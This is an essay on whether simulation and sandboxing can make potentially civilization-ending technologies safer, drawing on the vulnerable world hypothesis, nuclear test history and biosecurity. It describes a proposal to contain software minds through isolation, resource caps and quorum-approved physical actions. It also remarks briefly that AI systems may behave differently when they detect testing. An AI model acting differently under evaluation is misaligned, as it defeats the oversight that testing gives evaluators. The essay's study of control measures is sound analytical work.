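# Whether Simulated or Sandboxed Environments Can Make Dangerous Technologies Safer to Develop

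## Civilization-ending technologies and the proposal to contain them

Containment means studying, testing or running something dangerous in an environment that keeps its effects from spreading outside. Virologists handle lethal pathogens in sealed laboratories. Security researchers run malicious software on machines that can't reach the internet, and weapons physicists simulate how a warhead would behave without detonating one. An accident inside such an environment does far less harm than the same accident in the open, and people can learn from it and try again.

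With most technologies, people can try again after a failure. Engineers learned to build safe boilers and aircraft largely by studying ones that failed. A technology that could destroy civilization through one accident or malicious act would leave nobody to learn from the failure, which is why containing it looks attractive. One recent proposal would go further and move most of society into the contained environment too. Whether any of this could work depends first on the nature of the technology.

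### The urn and the black ball

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. The balls are ideas, discoveries and inventions, and they cannot be put back once drawn. Most of those drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody was choosing the balls with much care.

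The worry predates the metaphor. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, cites Bertrand Russell's 1945 address to the House of Lords about the atomic bomb as an early expression of the worry.

Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough instead.

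Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining his reasons, which would spread the secret. Perhaps he reaches President Roosevelt, and the government bans nuclear physics outside guarded facilities. Students and dismissed professors try to guess the reason for the ban, some succeed, and scientists abroad discover the trick on their own. Confiscating the materials also fails, because broken glass is everywhere and no economy can do without metal. Once the secret is out, extortionists, nihilists and people who are merely curious destroy one city after another. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live with informants and police raids. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb from the ruins.

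The real world escaped this because fissile material happens to be hard to produce. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), adds a calculation that makes the escape look narrower. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over four trillion joules. That much electricity costs on the order of $50,000 at a wholesale price of about five cents per kilowatt-hour, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

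The absence of a past catastrophe is only weak evidence that no easy recipe for disaster exists. Nielsen grants some force to the objection that chance would have set off any such recipe long ago, but he points out that chance explores only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange matter, while a person who understands matter can go straight to the dangerous arrangements. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in oxide. Fire is essentially unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers it. Inhabitants who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could nonetheless set the sands alight, and the heat would break down the carbon dioxide and feed the fire. The planet's long safety would be no evidence about what people with that knowledge could do, though the example does not show that Earth has such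 a recipe.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

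He uses that term for the present world order, which has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is also limited, and there is no dependable way to solve worldwide coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, there is a large population of actors with the usual range of human motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, but a few, called the "apocalyptic residual", would bring civilization down even if doing so harmed them greatly.

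Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. That is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less. The threshold is still well below extinction. Bostrom chose it because he thought people who dislike surveillance or world government might accept more of either to avoid devastation on that scale.

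A vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed, because the claim includes an "unless". Whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on who has it. Bostrom's remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, would change the world order the technology arrives in. Containment would try to change where people encounter the technology and how many of them have access to it.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering it accidentally devastates civilization. The developers mean well, and even with perfect coordination they would have gone ahead, because they believed the benefits outweighed the harms. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. Physicists give that outcome a negligible chance, but expert calculations are sometimes wrong, as the designers of the Castle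 Bravo bomb found in 1954 when it exploded with more than double the expected force.

In the Type-1 or "easy nukes" case, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still fit this case. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

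In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to use it. In Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", each Cold War superpower would have had reason to attack before the other did if missile submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Global warming would qualify if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Containment most plausibly applies to Type-0 and Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which the devastation starts with an accident or a few people.

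### An open question

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks that, given the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) try to quantify the catastrophic risk that comes with human ingenuity, reasoning that somebody needs to assess it if Bostrom's hypothesis is correct. Any such attempt has to rely on data that contain no black balls. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom on LessWrong, concludes that statistical analysis cannot determine whether the urn contains one until someone draws it or the urn is empty.

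A record without catastrophe does put a ceiling on the risk, under the right assumptions. If inventions were random draws from a fixed urn, then *n* draws without a black ball (a civilization-ending technology) would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a share of black balls above roughly 3/*n*. A thousand major inventions without a catastrophe would therefore still be compatible with a rate of about three black balls per thousand, which is a serious risk. These assumptions are also optimistic. Inventors reach later technologies only by way of earlier ones, so the balls still in the urn need not resemble those already drawn. And a civilization that drew a black ball would not survive to count it, so any civilization able to check its record would find no black balls.

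It may be more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable, as Nielsen (2026) does in *Which Future?*. He treats the answer as changing with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten the species. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he judges, bioengineering plausibly lets smaller actors cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. His 2023 notes also describe a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely to find capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even under the present world order. Most serious positions lie between that hypothesis and the opposite extreme.

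### How small chances accumulate

A technology that almost nobody would misuse can still be close to certain to destroy civilization, and the reason is arithmetical. Suppose that *N* people are each able to trigger a disaster. Each has the same chance *q* of doing so in a given year, by malice or by mistake, and each acts independently of the rest. One person gets through one year without triggering it with probability 1 − *q*. All *N* people get through *t* years with probability (1 − *q*)^(*Nt*). The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

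1 − (1 − *q*)^(*Nt*),

which for very small *q* is almost exactly 1 − e^(−*qNt*). Only the product of the three quantities matters.

If each of eight billion people (*N*) has a yearly chance (*q*) of one in ten billion of causing a disaster, the risk from any one person is too small to notice. But *qN* is 0.8, so the chance of disaster in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55 per cent. Over ten years it rises above 99.9 per cent. To keep the risk to 1 per cent over a century, *q* would have to fall to about one in 80 trillion.

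| People able to trigger disaster | Yearly chance for each | Risk in one year | Risk in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 55% | practically 100% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.8% | 55% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 trillion | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 1% |

The bottom row has the same result as the row above it, but for a different reason. The individuals are as dangerous as in the first row, and only a million of them have access.

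In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) built a model of civilizational survival on the same formula. He derives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, where *E* is the number of entities that control a means of ending civilization and *P* is the yearly chance that a given one of them uses it. For nuclear weapons he sets *E* at roughly 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median of a thousand years or more then requires each leader's yearly chance to stay below 0.035 per cent.

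Biotechnology worries Sotos more because *E* could jump. To estimate how far, he searched PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, for work on genetic techniques published over eight years. He found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more publications. If a new method gave 10,000 people the means to end civilization, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, the risk of civilization ending would reach 1 per cent within about ten years. With all 180,000 and the same yearly chance, his formula gives a median survival time of just under 40 years. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms today. The author count measures how many people have relevant skills, and is better read as an upper limit on *E*.

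The reliability of these results depends on Sotos's assumptions that *E* and *P* are constant, that the entities act independently, and that the first trigger ends civilization. Holding *E* and *P* constant probably makes the outlook too optimistic while technology is spreading, since growth of 1 per cent a year in *E* cuts a median lifespan of 600 years to about 190. Better defences would lengthen the lifespan by reducing the number of people whose attack could succeed. Sotos generalizes a 2013 model by the mathematician Joshua Cooper, which counts the whole population as potential attackers but assumes that each release kills about half of those alive, so extinction takes many releases.

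The formula also treats *q* as known, but nobody knows it. Suppose *q* has an even chance of being one in five billion or zero, with zero meaning that the technology does not exist. The average is still one in ten billion, but the risk over a century is now 50 per cent, rather than the near certainty given by the simple calculation. Accumulation makes disaster nearly inevitable only if each person has a real, persistent chance of causing it, which is much of what the vulnerable world hypothesis asserts. The calculation shows what would follow if a black ball existed, but it is not evidence that one does.

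This calculation sets a target for any safeguard. Let *s* be the share of attempts that get past the protection, so that the yearly rate of disasters becomes *qsN*. If *N* is eight billion people and *q* is one in ten billion, keeping the risk to 1 per cent a century requires *s* to be about one in 8,000. A safeguard that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would still leave a risk of nearly 8 per cent a century.

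### Kinds of contained environment

The words for contained environments overlap in ordinary use, which hides differences in how these environments fail. A simulation is a computer model run in place of a real process, so a simulated epidemic infects nobody. A simulation's weakness is its fidelity, or how closely the model matches the real process in the respects that matter. It cannot reveal anything the modellers left out.

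A sandbox is a closed environment where the actual technology runs with limited access to the outside. An analyst who opens a computer worm in a sandbox sees what it does, including behaviour that no modeller anticipated. But the worm is live, and it could escape through a gap in the sandbox. A sealed laboratory similarly contains physical material such as a virus, using filtered air, airlocks and protective suits instead of software restrictions.

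A backup is a stored copy from which people can restore a system after damage. It does not contain a dangerous technology, and it helps only if both the copy and the means to restore it survive.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme in which a regulator lets a company test a new product under supervision and on agreed terms. Supervision may catch problems early, but unlike other sandboxes, the scheme puts no physical or digital barrier around the product.

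Researchers who test AI systems often use "sandbox" for nearly all of this. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing and evaluating AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and the capture of evidence. It may be simulated, emulated, virtualized or a supervised part of the real world. They list five overlapping kinds:

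- simulation-based sandboxes;
- digital twins, which are virtual models linked by data to a physical asset;
- adversarial or security sandboxes, for staging attacks and faults;
- regulatory sandboxes;
- agent-based sandboxes, in which programs act on tools, websites and other software.

A definition this broad is useful for judging how much a test result proves, but working out whether something dangerous can escape requires the narrower terms.

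### A civilization that lives as software

Ivan Anokhin's essay *Why Civilization Goes Virtual* (January 2026) makes the most ambitious use of containment. It starts from the black ball and from accumulation. Anokhin imagines a planet-killing technology that anyone could set off by putting sand into a microwave. If it were widely accessible, the world would almost certainly be gone already, because given enough people and time, someone would set it off through malice, error or negligence. He names a nuclear-scale device, an engineered virus and "gray goo", the hypothetical self-replicating machines that consume everything around them. All are cheap for many actors to attempt, hard to stop once under way and possibly irreversible. He fears an outcome more extreme than Bostrom's threshold, in which no civilization, intelligent life or culture survives.

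One answer is total surveillance. Everyone would carry a device that monitors them continuously, so that somebody could intervene in time even if a dangerous technology required only sand and a microwave. Anokhin dislikes this and doubts that it would be enough. Some dangerous acts could be too fast to intercept or too ambiguous to classify in time, and others could be so novel that no detector would catch them without an intolerable number of false alarms.

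His alternative starts from the expectation that the first powerful artificial minds will be software running in data centres, with no permanent tie to any one body. Eventually, most intelligent beings might live this way, and humans with bodies might be rare or much changed. He leaves open whether these beings would be AI systems, digitized humans or hybrids. They would think, talk, build and coordinate in software, and would act on the physical world only through controlled interfaces such as robots and laboratories.

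Such a society would meet black balls in two places. Inside the virtual world, they would take forms such as software vulnerabilities, which Anokhin argues are more manageable than physical black balls. In the physical world, matter and energy are available everywhere to anyone who learns to do damage with them. Programs in a virtual world run on a host, which consists of the physical machines and their controlling software. A part of the host called the resource allocator limits how much computing power, memory and communication each program gets. If something starts to spread or use too much, the operators can slow it, cap it or shut it off before it takes over. They can also keep multiple backups and restart from them.

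Physical black balls would remain very dangerous, so Anokhin's scheme places its strictest controls on what software can do in the physical world. Physical actions would be slow. The system would log each one, limit how often they happen, require several layers of approval, and provide a way to pause or abort. Robots would mostly run constrained scripts, with little room to improvise. A quorum would supervise each robot body so that no single mind controlled it, making it unlikely that one malicious or mistaken agent could push through a catastrophic action. Far out in space, where delays make remote supervision unreliable, several randomly sampled agents would share the body and have to agree before any high-impact act.

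In exchange, everyday life would not be under total surveillance. Nobody would need to watch an agent chatting with friends or playing games. If the same agent proposed a change to the control code of a robot in a data centre, independent reviewers would examine the change before anyone deployed it. The scheme aims to reduce *s* in the formula, the share of attempts that get through, and does not depend on having fewer or better-behaved inhabitants.

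Anokhin presents this as an intuition, not a worked-out design. He says that none of it brings the probability of a black ball to zero, and claims only that a virtual society has more settings to adjust. He also says he wants a diverse society of minds to exist and explore many possible futures, and he thinks total surveillance would get in the way.

The argument relies on several protections, any of which could hold while another failed:

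- simulation, so that agents can try out designs and ideas without physical trials;
- isolation, so that software minds reach the physical world only through interfaces that others control;
- resource limits, so that no program can grow or spread beyond what the allocator grants it;
- backups and reboots, so that damage inside the virtual world is reversible;
- slow physical actions that need approval from several layers and that someone can halt partway;
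- constrained scripts for robots, in place of open-ended control;
- a quorum over each robot body, made up of agents independent enough that one bad one cannot carry the rest.

Anokhin wants agents to be free to debate new ideas, design experiments and run simulations, and he does not propose controlling information. His only hard restriction would begin where virtual activity turns into physical action.

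## Simulating a technology before building it

Simulation could, in principle, reveal a black ball, a technology that destroys civilization by default, before anyone builds it. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) proposes that researchers "peek ahead" by simulating a new technology instead of creating it. If the simulation revealed a black ball, they would leave the technology unbuilt or build it only with suitable precautions.

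Simulation would show people whether a technology was dangerous before they built it, but only if somebody had already imagined the technology in enough detail to simulate it. A specification detailed enough to simulate Bostrom's "easy nukes" would already contain all the information needed to build them.

Saad's proposal is brief and does not set out a procedure. Carrying it out would take at least five steps, each of which could introduce errors.

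First, the modellers choose which processes to include, and no amount of computing power makes up for one they leave out. They have to model people as well as physics. Physics can predict a bomb's yield, but whether the bomb is a black ball depends partly on who has it.

Modellers then calibrate the model, adjusting its uncertain numbers until its results match measurements. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes a simple case. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a prototype nuclear-weapons truck, loaded with mock weapons, into a barrier. They will use the crash data to build a simulation of many other crashes. No such data exists for a technology that nobody has built, so modellers have to extrapolate from whatever seems most similar.

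The third step is to run the model, which can introduce errors because computers approximate smooth equations on a grid of separate points and programmers make mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) collects examples of such mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java library went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only with very large lists.

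The researchers then compare the results with something independent, such as an observation or another team's model. They can't use observation to check the outcome that matters most here, because nobody would survive to report it. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk model against smaller, more frequent disasters, which helps if large disasters have the same causes as small ones. AI systems are also harder to test because they may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

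Finally, someone decides whether to build the technology. A false alarm would deprive the world of something useful, but failing to recognize a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, would be far worse. The people deciding may also want a particular answer, which can bias their choices in the earlier steps. Their decision does not bind anyone else who could build the same technology.

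### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists in the early nuclear weapons programme had to make such predictions about devices that nobody had exploded. They went through the same steps with far less computing power than a modern laboratory has. One of their best-known calculations was right and another was badly wrong.

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air so much that atomic nuclei in it would fuse, releasing energy that heated more air, until the reaction spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. The two concluded that they needed more experiments to rule it out. Hans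 Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure required. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not call ignition impossible.

The Manhattan Project exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test, in July 1945. It is hard to establish how confident its physicists were that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Bethe told the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had been completely certain, and had worried only that a component he had helped design would fail. Teller wrote a few months after the test that the risk had been greater than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the letter on his Nuclear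 Secrecy Blog, points out that Teller had a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubt, since doing so made him sound surer about the hydrogen bomb.

The fullest version of the argument is in a secret report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946. Wellerstein thinks its reasoning is probably similar to that used before Trinity, but he is not sure. According to the report, a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", so ignition would require a factor below 1.

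To estimate the energy gains, they used the reaction they considered most important, in which two nitrogen-14 nuclei collide and form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. It releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts, millions of times more than a chemical reaction between two molecules. They had no measurement of the reaction's cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, so they estimated it from the physical size of the nuclei. In one version, they also allowed for the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart.

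To calculate the losses, they followed the energy as it passed from the fusion products to electrons, which then emitted X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the surroundings. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, but the physicists concluded that only bombs far larger than those then planned could make the air hot enough for this to matter.

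The argument in the 1946 report was robust because it did not depend on knowing how fast nitrogen fuses. An estimate was enough as long as it was too high, and the report's assumptions deliberately exaggerated the danger. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction under any circumstances. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

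Exaggerating the known reactions does not protect against one that nobody has thought of. The 1946 report acknowledged a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" could maintain itself. It called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The physicist Percy Bridgman had raised a similar objection earlier that year, before an underwater bomb test. He doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what would happen in such unfamiliar conditions, and thought the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe was very weak.

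### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, weapons designers did overlook a reaction. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and got 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the prediction at 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at 5 to 6.

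The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. Between 37 and 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron strikes it. Tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, fuses readily with deuterium. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to be essentially inert. But the fast neutrons from fusion could also break lithium-7 into helium and tritium. The extra tritium produced more fusion and more fast neutrons, which split uranium in the casing around the fuel. This fission supplied 10 of the 15 megatons.

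The designers made the mistake in the first step, when they chose what to include in the model, so a faster computer would not have caught it. Ord and colleagues classify it as a failure of the model because the designers understood the underlying theory but applied it too narrowly. They also note that it happened in a serious experiment in a hard science, and that everyone involved knew the stakes were high.

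Fallout covered inhabited atolls to the east. The weather had turned unfavourable before the test, but the organizers went ahead without evacuating the islanders. Evacuation of the 154 Marshall Islanders began two days after the explosion, by which time those on Rongelap had received a whole-body dose of about 175 rad, enough to cause radiation sickness. The fallout also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom later died.

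Bravo was the first of six explosions that spring, and the designers revised their predictions for the others in light of it. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives both sets, in megatons:

| Test | Original prediction (range) | Prediction after Bravo (range) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
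| Yankee | – | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Four of the five original predicted ranges missed the actual yield, while four of the five ranges revised after Bravo contained it. Some of that improvement came from better physics and some from caution, which produced wide ranges such as 1 to 18 megatons. The revision made the central estimate for Nectar worse. The designers had learned about lithium-7 from Bravo, but their models were still missing other things. The revision didn't improve the prediction for Koon, which reportedly fizzled because neutrons from the bomb's first stage heated the second stage too early.

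With a black ball, nobody would get to compare the prediction with the actual result. The lesson from the ignition calculation is to assume the worst about anything nobody has measured. If the Bravo designers had assumed that lithium-7 would react, their upper limit for the yield would have been much higher. But a look-ahead programme that assumed the worst about every unknown would probably flag many harmless technologies as dangerous, and people would soon ignore its warnings.

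### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues put the problem into a formula. Suppose that a safety study calculates the probability of a catastrophe, *X*. The result holds only if the study's argument is sound, a condition they call *A*. The probability that matters to everyone else also has to cover the case in which the argument is unsound:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

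The vertical bar means "given that". If a study puts the risk at one in a billion, that number is P(*X* | *A*). Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The first term is then 0.999 billionths, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the study's figure, and the possible flaw accounts for about 99.9 per cent of it. If a refined calculation lowered the study's figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

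One in 1,000 may be too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. One analysis of the biomedical literature estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The risk given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has a good way to do so.

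They apply the formula to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One influential analysis put the risk that it would turn the Earth into strange matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

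The collider's safety case had a gap because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival, like a civilization's clean record, is flawed as evidence because only survivors can observe it. They corrected for this and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The flaw removed the reassurance the original argument had offered, but it didn't make a catastrophe likely, and the collider was safe as far as anyone can tell.

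When the calculated risk is one in a billion, an unknown error can have made the estimate too high by at most one in a billion, but it can have made it too low by far more. For ordinary risks, the error might just as well have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues also address the worry that applying the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They answer that no plausible mechanism links a pencil to the end of the world, and that not dropping it seems equally likely to cause disaster. That answer would not help with a technology that people are simulating because they suspect such a mechanism.

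The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed in only one in a million cases. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had this structure. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that did not evaporate probably could not lose their electric charge, as a dangerous one would have to, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two simulations of Castle Bravo would have been much less reassuring if both teams had treated lithium-7 as inert.

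The same reasoning shows how accurate a look-ahead programme would have to be. Suppose that three inventions in a thousand are black balls, a rate that a clean record of a thousand inventions could not exclude. Building the next thousand without screening would give a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one black ball. If simulation caught nine black balls out of ten, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, simulation could miss no more than about one black ball in 300, assuming that nobody built the inventions it flagged.

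### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The American stockpile stewardship programme is the longest-running attempt to replace dangerous tests with simulation. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992, and its weapons laboratories have since used computer models to judge whether its warheads would still work. The models simulate a detonation from the moment conventional explosives compress the plutonium core, through the chain reaction, to the fusion stage. They also help scientists work out how an ageing or replaced part would affect the result.

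These models depend heavily on data from past nuclear tests. The United States carried out more than a thousand, more than any other country, and its scientists check their simulations against the measurements. They also add new data from experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (nuclear-news, 2026) describes a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque that should subject weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast by the end of the decade.

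The programme seems to do its job well. One concern was that plutonium cores would deteriorate after decades in warheads. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, found that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that this does not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, note that earlier assessments reached the same conclusion. They criticize the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, for hurrying to make new cores anyway. Still, the United States has not checked a prediction with a full nuclear explosion since 1992, so the evidence that the simulations are right comes from smaller experiments and old tests.

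Whether that is enough became a political question in late 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests and others thought it was about missiles. Later statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

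The experts Losey (2025) consulted for *Experts* thought full tests would backfire, because other countries would resume testing too and get a chance to catch up. The country with the most test data gains the most when everyone has to rely on simulation.

An agreement not to test also depends on the ability to detect cheating. In September 2026, the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the aim was to better detect a type of test that China is alleged to conduct in secret. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that Washington was pressing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

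Stewardship is weak support for Saad's proposal to simulate first, because the explosions came before the simulations and made them trustworthy. The simulations also keep a dangerous technology working, and the experiments behind them help designers check that new warheads will have the desired effect.

### When simulation can replace a risky biological experiment

Biologists face a similar choice on a smaller scale in gain-of-function research, where they give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might become more dangerous. An accident could release the pathogen. Saad suggests that simulated tests could replace some of this work. They might also replace challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment.

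Simulations have already outperformed live experiments at some tasks. Saad cites a 2017 study in which computer models based on human biology predicted which drugs would harm the human heart more accurately than animal experiments did. In 2022 the United States dropped its federal requirement to test new drugs on animals before people, which should make it easier to replace animal tests with simulations.

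Conditions for the heart model were favourable. Researchers can measure a drug's effect on heart cells in a dish without endangering anyone, and they can check the model against drugs with known effects on patients. They are also looking for a fairly narrow answer.

Whether a virus that does not exist yet would spread depends on how its proteins work, how immune systems respond and how people behave. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predict the shapes of proteins with high accuracy, but shape is only part of the problem. To check a prediction that a particular mutation makes a virus more contagious, someone would have to create the virus, which is the experiment the simulation was supposed to replace.

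Researchers can learn some of what they need from harmless relatives of a dangerous virus, or from mutations that have already occurred in nature. That may be enough to show that some experiments are unnecessary. Simulation can completely replace dangerous experiments only where safe measurements determine the answer. Even then, it carries a risk, because a model that can recognize a harmful design can also help someone find one.

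### Minds inside the simulation

Physics and biology alone cannot show whether a technology is a black ball, because that depends largely on what people would do with it. An accurate simulation would therefore need to include a society. Even crude simulated societies can be informative. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling used very simple agents to show that slight preferences about neighbours can divide a mixed population into separate groups. But agents that simple could not show whether a real person would use a civilization-ending device, and improving them might eventually create minds that can suffer.

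Saad lists this among the ways a simulation could itself be a catastrophe. Researchers who wanted to know how often nuclear war occurs, for example, might simulate the twenty-first century many times to get a large enough sample, then count the wars. If the inhabitants were conscious, each war would kill real victims.

Suppose researchers want to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that people with access to some technology each have less than a one in ten billion chance per year of causing a disaster. The accumulation formula from the previous section gives a requirement of about 30 billion simulated person-years without a disaster, or nearly four years of life for everyone now alive. Establishing the far lower target of one in 80 trillion by direct observation would take 240 trillion person-years, or 30,000 years for the same population. Statisticians could reduce the total by concentrating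 on the most dangerous people and moments, but then a larger share of the simulated lives would end in disaster.

No one knows whether software can be conscious. Saad, a philosopher, puts the chance that large simulations with conscious minds become feasible within a century at about 60 per cent, if technological progress continues. If they do, he gives a 40 per cent chance that people will run them on a large scale without realizing that they contain conscious minds. The combined chance is about 24 per cent. These estimates are his own judgements and are not based on data, but the second reflects a real difficulty. No theory of consciousness is generally accepted, so researchers have no reliable way to test whether their simulations are conscious.

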